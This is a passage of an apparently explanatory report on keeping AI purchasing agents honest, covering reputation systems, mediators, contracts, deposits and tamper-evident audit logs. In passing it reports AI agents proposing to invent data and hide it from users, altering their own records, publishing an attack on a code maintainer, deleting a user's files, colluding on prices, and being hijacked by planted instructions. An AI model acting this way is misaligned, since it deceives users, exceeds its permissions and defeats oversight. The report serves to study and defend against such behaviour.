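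| Programming, 18 agents | 92.9% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| Logic puzzles, 6 agents | 64.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| Logic puzzles, 18 agents | 70.5% | 66.2% | 60.3% |

DRF also had the lowest average cost, although the researchers assigned the costs at random.

These results are encouraging for a company that wants to find weak agents in its own team, but they are weak evidence of how well DRF would work among strangers. The published instructions set an ability level for solving tasks but not for grading, so even the weak agents may have graded fairly. DRF would also give little protection against a group of fake graders. It weights each grade by *e* raised to the grader's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1, so the most trusted grader counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted, and three fake graders could outvote it.

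The formula for lowering reputation also seems to contain an error. As printed, it lowers a reputation of 0.5 by 0.025 for a grade of 50 out of 100 but by only 0.005 for a grade of 10. The paper's text describes larger losses for lower grades, so the code is worth checking before using DRF.

### Limiting what false identities can gain

In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), each agent sets a limit, in money, on how far it trusts each agent it knows. A buyer can pay a stranger only if a chain of these trust links, or several chains together, has enough unused limit to cover the whole payment. AgentValve then reserves that amount on every link. If the buyer is satisfied, AgentValve releases the reserved amount and raises the buyer's direct limit for the seller by the amount of the purchase. If the buyer reports a bad deal, AgentValve permanently removes the reserved amount from the limits.

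Suppose two honest firms each trust one member of a fraud ring up to $10,000, and no other honest party trusts any member. Every payment from an honest buyer to the ring must pass through one of those two links, so honest buyers can have at most $20,000 at risk with the ring at any moment. Inventing thousands of members that praise one another doesn't raise this limit. In tests with 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, but it grew 10,000-fold when the researchers instead based payments on the number or value of good reviews.

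The limit caps the amount at risk at any one moment, not total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, that part of the limit becomes available again and the ring can use it for another theft. A patient supplier can earn a larger limit. After delivering ten $1,000 orders that the purchasing firm rates well, it has a direct limit of $10,000 and can disappear with the payment for the next order.

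AgentValve would also turn away many honest customers today. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from real Ethereum payments. At most half of the requested payments went through, mostly because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties by any route. In a simulated network with six links per agent, nearly all payments went through.

Longer chains let more payments through but also let malicious buyers do more damage. A buyer can pay honest sellers and then falsely report bad deals to use up the trust between other honest agents. With chains of up to ten links, each dollar the buyer pays can destroy at most nine dollars of trust. Limiting chains to two links lowers that maximum to one dollar, but in the strictest setting tested, with a single two-link chain per payment, only 13 per cent of payments went through.

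The processing charge is small, at 4 to 21 cents for a payment over a single link. An unknown supplier pays much more to receive its first orders, because it is charged a non-refundable fee equal to its starting limit. A supplier that earned $1,000 on each $10,000 order would need ten orders to recover the fee for a $10,000 limit. It could start with a $500 limit and build up, but then it couldn't accept the purchasing firm's orders for some time. The system also depends on a few trusted agents to provide the first links, and somebody has to choose them.

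### The firm's own record

The purchasing firm already has a record of its own 1,000 orders a year, which outsiders can't fill with fake ratings. To use it well, the firm needs to know whether its ten bad orders came from ten different suppliers or mostly from one or two.

If bad orders are mostly due to bad luck, a supplier's history says little about its next order. The firm might then start each supplier with an assumed history of 99 good orders and 1 bad one. One bad order would raise the estimated chance of another from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, while 20 good orders instead would lower it only to 0.8 per cent. If a few bad suppliers cause most of the trouble, the assumed history should carry less weight, perhaps as much as a single order, with the same starting estimate of 1 per cent. One bad order would then raise the estimate to about 50 per cent, while 20 good orders instead would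 lower it to about 0.05 per cent.

For a reviewer who rejects nine bad orders in ten, and leaving the filter aside, the value of checking the next order would be:

| Supplier's history with the firm | If bad orders are mostly luck | If a few suppliers cause most of them |
|---|---|---|
| No orders yet | $72 | $72 |
| One bad order | $143 | $3,636 |
| 20 good orders | $60 | $3 |

At $10 a check, the firm should review a new supplier's first order in either case. It can stop reviewing a supplier after 20 good orders only if a few bad suppliers cause most of its losses. Even then, it should resume reviews if the supplier changes its agent's model or asks for an unusually large order.

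## Using mediators and contracts to make cooperation pay

A reputation record does little to deter a supplier that is about to close or change its name. The purchasing firm can instead make cheating on the current order less profitable, by having a third party act for both sides or by using a contract that takes money from whoever cheats.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Friedman and Resnick's model of disposable names used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. In the version below, agents A and B each choose to cooperate or defect (cheat) without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff in points, then B's.

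| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each by both cooperating. Joint defection is an equilibrium, which means neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

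### A mediator that moves for both agents

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the game theorists Monderer and Tennenholtz's formal definition of a mediator. Their mediator has a plan for every group of players that might delegate to it. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) explains that the mediator can act only for players that delegate to it, so an agent that stays out still makes its own choice.

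Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If A and B both delegate, each gets 2. If only B delegates, the mediator defects for B, so A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

Delegating is also safe. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A. A then gets 1 if B defects and 3 if B cooperates, the same as if A had defected itself. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and does better whenever B delegates too.

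### A contract that makes a defector pay

Under a contract, the agents still choose their own moves, but the payoffs change. Suppose A and B agree beforehand that whoever defects pays the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the two payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns A half a point more than defecting, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperating the better choice. Economists call such transfers side payments. If both agents cooperate, nobody has to make one. Monderer and Tennenholtz also studied an outside party that promises the players payments but can't communicate with them, according to *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023).

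A supplier to the purchasing firm earns $1,000 by filling an order and $8,000 by stealing the payment, so a contract would have to impose a penalty of more than $7,000 for stealing to make filling the order more profitable. A penalty of $8,000 would also cover the firm's loss. The firm still has to collect the money, which is easier if the supplier has deposited it in advance.

### Playing again

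Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without a mediator or a contract. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If the chance of another round is always *δ*, an agent that keeps cooperating expects

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2 / (1 − *δ*).

An agent that defects now gets 3 points in this round and 1 in every later round, or

3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if *δ* is one half or more. At *δ* = 0.8, for example, an agent expects 10 points from cooperating and 7 from defecting. The agents must not know which round is the last. If they knew, they would both defect in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

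The firm's suppliers are more tempted to cheat. If the firm never buys again from a supplier that cheats, honesty is worth $1,000 / (1 − *δ*) to the supplier, compared with $8,000 for cheating once. Repeat business therefore keeps a supplier honest only if the chance of another order, *δ*, is at least 87.5 per cent.

### What language models did in four games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these arrangements using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and had it play against all the others in four games:

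- The prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above.
- A public goods game, in which three players can each put a point into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and shares it equally, so each contributor gets back only half a point of its own money.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its price plus $2, and the other gets that same lower price minus $2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly.
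- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a design. The agents then voted for all the designs they approved of, and the design with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent could then choose whether to delegate to the winning mediator. A winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

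In the repeated games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Under repetition, an agent kept the same partners, while under reputation it got new partners every round and saw their recent moves. In a fuller version of the reputation condition, it also saw how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.

The table gives the share of the possible gain that the agents achieved. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

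| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' own moves | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not reported |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not reported |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
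| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without any mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Contracts did better than mediation on average, almost entirely because of the public goods game, where three agents had to delegate to the mediator instead of two. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". For a deal between two parties, these results give little reason to prefer a contract to a mediator.

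Contracts can also divide the gain very unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 per cent of the full cooperative gain on average, while GPT-4o earned 45 per cent. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Its score varied a lot between runs, but a firm should still check that its agent doesn't sign a contract that leaves the firm worse off than no deal.

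### What happened after selection

Users tend to drop agents that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues calculated the effect of this by starting with equal numbers of each model and shifting towards the higher scorers over 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, the more cooperative agents disappeared and the gain fell to 2 per cent. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that used the mechanism well took over, and the gain rose to 99 or 100 per cent.

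This is encouraging, because competition between agents would otherwise tend to reward defection. But the calculation reused the scores from the original games, so the models did not learn or change. Tewolde and colleagues also did not build an agent specifically to exploit the mechanisms, which they leave for future work. They did not run the calculation for reputation, because it needs a separate score for each match-up, and the reputation games changed partners constantly.

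### Why reputation did so poorly

Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediation, contracts, repetition, and reputation with the fuller record can all support full cooperation as an equilibrium. Repetition and reputation do so only if another round is likely enough, as it was in the experiment. So the theory did not predict the gap between 80 per cent with contracts and 23 per cent with reputation.

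However, the proof shows only that cooperation is possible. Under every mechanism, there is also an equilibrium in which all agents defect and refuse any contract, and the proof doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach.

The gap probably arises because the mechanisms differ in how much each agent has to believe about the others. Under a good contract, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other side does. Under the mediator described above, delegating is never worse than defecting. With repetition, an agent has to expect its partner to reciprocate, and with reputation, it has to expect strangers to read its record, interpret it as intended and reward it. The models' explanations fit this account, as 58 per cent of those given under reputation mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended.

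The models also gave one another little reason to build a good record. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Giving the models a fuller record made matters worse, although in theory it should have helped. An agent that defects to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself unless others can see whom it was punishing. The fuller record showed this, but as a long nested list of past matches that the models may have struggled to use. The models also did not respond to the prospect of future rounds as theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, with only partners' own moves shown, the gain was 54 per cent when the chance of another round was 70 per cent, but only 32 per cent when the chance was 90 per cent.

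Models can use simpler records. In *SODE* (2026), agents saw a public score for each opponent and generally cooperated more with high-scoring ones. Models with reasoning were more selective than those without.

### An experiment with gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that agents cooperated much more when they could describe one another's conduct in words. In their main game, nine agents took turns as donor and recipient, and no two agents met twice. A donor could give up 1 point so that the recipient gained 5. The recipient then posted a message that every agent could read, in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. The researchers tested eight models, using the same model for all nine agents in a group.

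They also replaced the messages with a 0 or 1. In one version, they told the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, and in another they did not explain the numbers. The table shows how often donors cooperated.

| What other agents could read | Average of eight models | o4-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 or 1, with no agreed meaning | 43% | 20% | 19% |
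| 0 or 1, with an agreed meaning | 77% | 99% | 36% |
| A message in words | 86% | 98% | 69% |

Most of the improvement over a bare signal came from agreeing on what the signal meant. Some models, such as Qwen3-235B, also benefited a lot from words, while o4-mini did just as well without them.

This helps explain why reputation looked so much weaker in CoopEval, where agents saw raw lists of moves and had to decide for themselves what counted as good behaviour. Agents in the gossip experiment instead read a judgement by someone who had been there. They were also copies of one model, which may all interpret praise and criticism the same way, whereas CoopEval mixed six models.

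The payoffs also made cooperation easier in Zhu and colleagues' game than in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. Zhu and colleagues proved that gossip can sustain cooperation if a point in the next round is worth at least *c*/*b* of a point now, where *c* is what the donor gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. That threshold was one fifth in their game, and they told agents to value a point in the next round at 0.99 of a point now. In CoopEval's game, a cooperating player gave up 1 point to give the other player only 2, and the chance of another round was 0.8. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences.

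In a second game, both agents chose at the same time, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but with the same generous cost and benefit as in the first game. The average cooperation rate with gossip was 65 per cent, and individual models ranged from 17 to 100 per cent.

Cooperation among the reasoning models depended on the game having no known end. When told that the donation game would end after 36 rounds, all four cooperated at most 2 per cent of the time, even with gossip. GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96 per cent of the time, although defecting would have earned it more.

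Zhu and colleagues tested gossip against lying by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, though two liars are a much weaker threat than thousands of Sybil identities. When donors could also post reports about themselves, cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick and from 69 per cent to zero with Qwen3-235B.

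The test closest to the purchasing firm's situation had six buyers and six sellers. Sellers could save money by making poor goods, and buyers could post reviews. Across the eight models, reviews raised the average share of high-quality goods from about 20 to 68 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode, the share rose from 11 to 99 per cent, but with GPT-4o mini it rose only from 0 to 13 per cent.

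All the agents in these tests read the same public log. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites earlier theory in which rules for judging reputations can become unstable when observers have different, error-prone information. Even so, the gossip experiment gives marketplaces another reason to give each rating a fixed meaning, and it suggests showing agents a clear judgement of past conduct, with the raw history available as support.

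### From points to purchase orders

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 1.5 times what it would by cooperating, whereas one of the firm's suppliers earns eight times as much by cheating as by delivering. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also links agents' cooperation to the size of the payoffs, so behaviour in a game for 2 or 3 points may not carry over to a $10,000 order.

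The agents in CoopEval also knew every payoff exactly. The firm doesn't know a supplier's costs, so it can't be sure how large a penalty has to be. If it guesses that cheating earns $4,000 more than delivering and sets the penalty at $5,000, a supplier that actually gains $7,000 more will still cheat.

Enforcement was also free and perfect. The computer running the game detected every defection and moved the points at once. With a real contract, someone has to find out whether the chairs arrived and, if they didn't, get the money from the supplier. People can also interpret the wording of a real contract differently. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies this problem by having agents negotiate trades, using both ordinary-language contracts judged by another language model and contracts written in a fixed format.

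A mediator avoids some of these problems by making the moves itself, but only for moves it controls. It could release a payment and a software licence at the same moment, but most of the firm's orders are for physical goods such as chairs, and for those it could control only the payment.

All six models tested in CoopEval date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may use mediators and contracts better, since the weakest results under both came from GPT-4o, but they may also be better at writing contracts that favour themselves. Tewolde and colleagues ran each pairing only three times, so a result for any one pair could easily be luck. The averages are more reliable because they draw on more than 50,000 decisions. However, they cover only four games, and results differed widely between games.

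Even a well-designed mechanism may go unused. If every supplier ignores the mediator and defects, the firm gains nothing by being the only one to delegate to it. A marketplace could solve this by making delegation the default or admitting only suppliers that have signed a standard contract.

Cooperation between agents can also hurt everyone else. In the traveller's dilemma, the cooperative result is that two sellers both charge $5 instead of undercutting each other, so their customers pay more. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude. For example, two of the firm's suppliers could use a mediator to keep their prices high, so a marketplace should refuse to enforce price agreements between competitors.

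### Who should run the mediator

Theorists usually assume the mediator is honest. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021), for example, treats it as a player that has no payoff and follows a strategy everyone knows. A real mediator is a company, or a program that a company maintains. CoopEval didn't test a dishonest mediator.

Suppose the mediator secretly favours the supplier in a share *x* of deals by defecting for the supplier while cooperating for the firm. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the firm gets 0 in those deals and 2 in the rest, for an average of 2 − 2*x*. If it leaves, it gets 1. The firm therefore does better by leaving only if the mediator cheats it in more than half of its deals, so the freedom to leave gives it little protection, even if it knows exactly how often it is cheated.

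CoopEval's mediators had to make the same move for every agent that delegated, which rules out this kind of favouritism. Equal treatment is harder to define when one side pays and the other ships goods. The mediator should therefore give both sides a signed record of each decision, so either can check whether the mediator followed its published rule.

Neither the firm, the supplier, nor the provider of either side's agent should run the mediator. A marketplace is the obvious candidate because it already handles the orders and payments. But if it earns a commission on every completed sale, it gains by releasing payments it should hold. Charging both sides a flat fee whether or not the sale goes through would remove that incentive. For a simple rule, such as exchanging a payment for a licence, a smart contract could act as the mediator, and both sides could read its code before delegating to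 it.

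## Backing an agent's promises with a deposit

A contract penalty deters a supplier only if the firm can collect it. With a deposit, the supplier hands the money to a neutral holder or a smart contract before the order, so the firm can collect even if the supplier gave a false name or has since shut down.

### How large the deposit must be

A supplier has more to lose than to gain by cheating if

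*p* × (*D* + *V*) > *g*.

Here *g* is the gain from cheating, *D* is the deposit, *V* is the value of the future business the supplier would lose, and *p* is the chance that the firm proves the breach and takes the deposit.

A supplier that keeps the purchasing firm's payment and ships nothing gains $8,000. Suppose the firm can prove this 80 per cent of the time and the supplier has no future business to lose. The deposit must then exceed $8,000 / 0.8 = $10,000, which is $2,000 more than the supplier stands to gain. (Subtracting the $1,000 that the supplier would have earned by delivering lowers this to $8,750.)

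Future business can replace part of the deposit. If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another order, the supplier's future profits are worth $4,000, and a deposit of just over $6,000 is enough. *AME* (2026), which models payments to contributors in generative AI markets, finds that a large enough loss of future revenue deters cheating even when deposits are low. But a supplier that can return under a new name loses less of its future revenue.

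The condition assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even when caught. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a design for holding supply chains to account, also works out the case in which the victim gets its money back. The deposit then only has to exceed

*g* × (1 − *p*) / *p*,

or $2,000 for the firm's supplier. Cochinescu still recommends planning for the larger figure, because in physical trade the payment has often cleared before anyone notices the fraud.

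The harder cheating is to detect, the larger the deposit must be. If the firm could prove only 40 per cent of thefts, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) calculates deposits for sensors that might report false measurements. The minimum deposit was 4.1 times the gain when the manipulation was large, but 36.8 times when it was small enough to pass for ordinary error. When the check could not tell honest reports from false ones, no deposit worked, because honest sources would lose theirs just as often.

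Adding observers can reduce the required deposit. If each of five observers has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a theft, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The required deposit falls from about $26,700 with one observer to $9,600 with five. But observers who run the same check on the same records will miss the same things, so they count as one. Collusion can also remove the benefit. *AgentCity* (2026) considers a job that three agents carry out, with a majority vote to settle the result. If two of them collude, the chance of detection is zero.

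### What the locked money costs

The firm has about 20 orders open at any time, so its suppliers would have a total of $200,000 locked up. If they could otherwise earn 5 per cent on that money, the deposits would cost them $10,000 a year, or $10 an order. The suppliers would probably add this to their prices. Since the firm now loses an average of $80 an order, it would save money if the deposits prevented more than one bad order in eight.

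The cost rises with the time each deposit stays locked. With 1,000 orders a year and 20 open at once, each order is open for about a week. If the firm also had 30 days after delivery to report a problem, about 102 deposits would be locked at once, costing roughly $51,000 a year, or $51 an order.

Small suppliers may find it harder to raise $10,000 in cash than to forgo the interest on it. A deposit can therefore exclude honest newcomers while admitting well-funded cheats, whom it deters only if it is large enough.

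If deposits earned 4 per cent interest, the suppliers would lose only $2,000 a year on their $200,000. The cost of locking up money also affects behaviour, because an honest agent bears it for as long as it stays in business. In the model in *Tempting the Agent*, a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for a well-established agent if locking up money costs more per period than the rate at which the agent discounts future earnings. The paper also shows that, when reputations change very slowly, raising the deposit never makes an agent cheat if it would otherwise have stayed honest.

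Escrow is often cheaper than a deposit. If the firm's payment stays in escrow until the chairs arrive, the supplier gains nothing by failing to ship them, so no deposit is needed. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recommends escrow for jobs in which the customer risks only the fee. It adds insurance, and possibly a deposit from the seller, for jobs in which an agent controls the customer's money before anyone can check the result. The same reasoning applies to data. Withholding a fee would have done little to compensate PocketOS, whose agent could delete the live database.

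They also simulated 5,000 jobs of the riskier kind. Failures fell by 7 to 31 per cent, depending on how the deposit rose with the estimated risk. But the simulation fixed each seller's chance of failing in advance, so a deposit could prevent a failure only by stopping the job. The researchers also assumed that 90 per cent of sellers would post a very small deposit and only 10 per cent would post one equal to the value of the deal. If that assumption is roughly right, the firm's $10,000 requirement would drive away most of its suppliers.

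### Verifiable agent insurance, step by step

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a deposit system for agents' providers, designed and built at Carnegie Mellon University. Each provider pays claims from its own money, so despite its name the system doesn't pool risk as an insurer does.

Suppose the provider of the firm's purchasing agent promises that the agent will pay only accounts on the firm's supplier list. The provider writes this promise as a rule that a program can test against the execution trace, with settings such as the name of the payment tool and the permitted accounts. The same trace and settings always produce the same verdict. The researchers wrote five kinds of rule, covering actions that need permission, actions outside an agreed scope, payments, recipients of data, and limits on how often or how much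 an agent may do something. The provider records a fingerprint of the rule and its settings on a public ledger, so it can't later change the promise unnoticed.

Next, the provider sets a fixed payout for each proven violation and deposits a reserve in a smart contract. The reserve must cover at least one payout. In the paper's example, a reserve of 1 ether covers ten payouts of 0.1 ether each.

While the agent works, software in the harness adds each tool call to the trace. It also records approvals, which count only if they came before the call and covered exactly that call. After each entry, the software sends the user a signed fingerprint of the whole trace so far. The trace stays with the provider because it may contain private data.

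A dishonest provider could still let a payment through and never record it. To prevent this, the software signs an announcement of each tool call and runs the call only after the user's program has stored the announcement. By default, it also posts a fingerprint on the ledger after ten new records or 30 seconds, which protects users who keep no copies.

If the firm discovers a payment to an unlisted account, it files a claim with its latest signed fingerprint and posts a bond. The contract sets the payout aside. The provider then has three days to send the trace and settings to an independent verifier, which checks them against the fingerprints and runs the rule. If the rule was broken, the firm receives the payout and gets its bond back. The same happens if the provider sends nothing or sends a trace that doesn't match. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. Each promise pays out at most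 once per session.

With an $8,000 payout and a $500 bond, filing a claim is worthwhile if the chance of winning is more than 500 / 8,500, or about 6 per cent. A bond of that size would discourage hopeless claims but not doubtful ones.

Some designs discussed for ERC-8183, a draft standard for paying agents through escrow, destroy a forfeited deposit instead of giving it to the injured party. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) objects that this punishes the provider but leaves the buyer with the loss. Moonbeam has a commercial interest in this argument because it plans to sell guarantees of this kind once it deploys its contracts. Still, users have little reason to post a bond and file a claim if they get nothing, and a provider that expects no claims has little to fear from breaking its promises.

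Moonbeam would limit the payment to the damage so that nobody profits from being wronged. Hua and colleagues' fixed payout is simpler but may be far above or below the loss. Measuring the loss requires an arbitrator or an agreed formula based on repair records, as Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner propose in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026).

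### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An agent's summary of its work may be mistaken or deliberately false. Hua and colleagues cite an agent that OpenAI observed during training, which wrote a summary proposing to invent missing data and hide this from the user. Agents in the Hugging Face attack also altered some of their own records. The provider's account isn't much more reliable, since the provider would have to pay.

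*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) therefore has the software around the model sign a receipt for every tool call. If the agent reports five search results and the receipt shows three, a program can detect the difference. It can also detect calls that the agent invented or left out of its report.

The provider could still edit the stored records later. Hashes make such edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

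*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*).

If the provider changes record 4 so that a payment seems to have gone to a listed account, the fourth fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The checking program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recalculates the chain from a fixed starting value and reports the first mismatch.

A provider that controls the whole log could change record 4 and then recalculate every later fingerprint. Only comparing the log with a copy kept elsewhere would reveal the change, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out. The user's signed fingerprints are such copies.

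Hua and colleagues tested this by filing 16 claims on Base, a low-cost ledger built on Ethereum. In two, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder and the provider had deleted the record before posting any fingerprint of it. Of these two claims, only the one with the user's signed fingerprint succeeded. The other 14 claims, some of which involved altered evidence or actions that broke no rule, all ended correctly.

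Hash chains can also be compatible with privacy. In *aiAuthZ*, the fingerprints are computed from digests of the private contents, so a company can erase the contents after a set period and still verify the chain. Logging each event takes very little time and storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event for one such log.

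But hashes can show only that nobody has changed a record, not that it was true when it was made. Cochinescu's system can take a supplier's deposit automatically if the supplier signs two claims that can't both be true, such as that the same batch was in two places at once. This check doesn't catch a supplier whose false claims are consistent with each other. If the supplier signs that 40 chairs arrived and the firm signs that they didn't, the records show that they disagree but not who is lying. The firm will therefore find it easier to enforce a promise about its own agent's payments than one about a supplier's deliveries.

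### How many violations the system detected

Hua and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks and checked whether their rules detected at least one violation in each run that contained any. Besides AgentDojo, they used τ³-bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a shop, and ClawsBench, which tests office work. For the last two, they also improved the records. In τ³-bench, for example, they gave the agent a tool for requesting approval, so that the user's answer was recorded separately instead of as a sentence in the conversation.

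| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected with existing records | Detected with better records | False alarms, existing records | False alarms, better records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | not tested | 16 of 194 | not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

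The totals for better records reuse AgentDojo's original results.

AgentDojo raises the average detection rate a lot. Without it, the system detected 52 of 282 violating runs (18.4 per cent) with existing records and 167 (59.2 per cent) with better records. AgentDojo's attacks often send money or data to an address the user never mentioned, which is easy to detect with a list of permitted recipients. One of the promises forbade sending a specific phishing link, which a real provider wouldn't know in advance.

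Lower detection rates require larger deposits. If every detected violation led to a successful claim, deterring a provider would require a potential loss of 5.4 times its gain at a detection rate of 18.4 per cent, and 1.7 times at 59.2 per cent. In practice, users also have to notice the violation and file a claim. Moonbeam cites a participant in the ERC-8183 discussion who counted 12 requests to resolve a dispute among 96,475 registered agents on one ledger, though many of those agents may never have done any work.

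The labels are another weakness. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three language models voted on whether each run contained a violation. Two people then checked 30 runs from each benchmark and settled their disagreements. The models' vote matched theirs on 27 of the τ³-bench runs but only 24 of the ClawsBench runs. The people found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, and the models had caught only one of them. The true number of violations in ClawsBench is therefore probably higher than eight. Some of the "false" alarms may also be real, since the people counted one of the five false alarms as a violation.

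A run also counted as detected even if the violation flagged wasn't the one the labellers had found. On τ³-bench, at least one flagged rule matched the labellers' findings in 44 of the 49 detected runs. The false-alarm rate on that benchmark is based on only 53 clean runs, because the two models tested broke a rule in most of their runs.

Most false alarms came from information that the rules couldn't take into account. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and included her address. The address wasn't on the list of permitted recipients, so the rule counted the email as a violation. A user who noticed this could claim the payout, and the provider would lose money even though its agent had done as asked.

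At a false-alarm rate of 6.7 per cent, a $10,000 payout would cost an honest provider up to $670 a session on average. If a firm pays $500 a month for its agent, a single wrong payout would cost the provider more than a year's fees. So providers will probably offer small payouts or very narrow promises until the records improve.

The main expense is the money in the reserve, and running the system costs very little by comparison. Ledger fees are under one cent a session, not counting the cost of registering the promise and opening the session. Recording adds less than 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or less than 80 with signed fingerprints.

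### What the deposit does not cover

The rules have to be objective. A program can test "never send money to account 183509", but not "never send money to people I don't like". Hua and colleagues describe an agent that reportedly published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A trace could contain the article, but a program applying such rules could not determine whether it was defamatory.

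General-purpose tools cause problems even when the rule is clear. In another case, a helper agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder name wrong and ran a command that deleted files throughout a user's home directory. A rule could check whether the user had approved that exact command, but not which files it would delete.

Everyone also has to trust the verifier. A corrupt verifier could reject good claims or give away the reserve. If the verifier does nothing for ten days, the user can withdraw the claim, recover the bond and file again, but this does not protect against a wrong verdict. Hua and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it had run the check correctly, which the smart contract could verify without seeing the trace. They built only the version with a trusted verifier.

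Delegation leaves a gap here, as it does with filters, because a helper agent's payment won't appear in the trace if the helper's harness lacks the recording software. Requiring a deposit from each agent in a chain only partly solves this. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one developer imagined an agent whose bad work passes its check and causes a failure three agents later. The customer would then have to claim against the last agent, which may have done nothing wrong.

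Users can also provoke violations on purpose, for example by planting instructions for the agent to find. Hua and colleagues would pay such claims, because an agent should keep its promises even under attack. This gives providers a reason to make their agents harder to manipulate, but it could also make attacking them profitable. The bond doesn't discourage these attacks, since the user files a claim only after one has worked. With an $8,000 payout, a user who succeeds once in 100 sessions averages $80 a session. Limiting payouts to the user's actual loss would remove most of the profit.

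The provider can use the same trick against its own customers. It opens sessions under other names, makes its agent break the promise, and claims the reserve back before real users file. The contract pays claims in the order they arrive, so later claimants must wait for a new deposit that may never come. Users can check the reserve before a session, but the provider can empty it afterwards. Hua and colleagues note that anyone could see the reserve had been emptied, so the provider would lose its reputation. That is a weak deterrent if the provider can start again under a new name.

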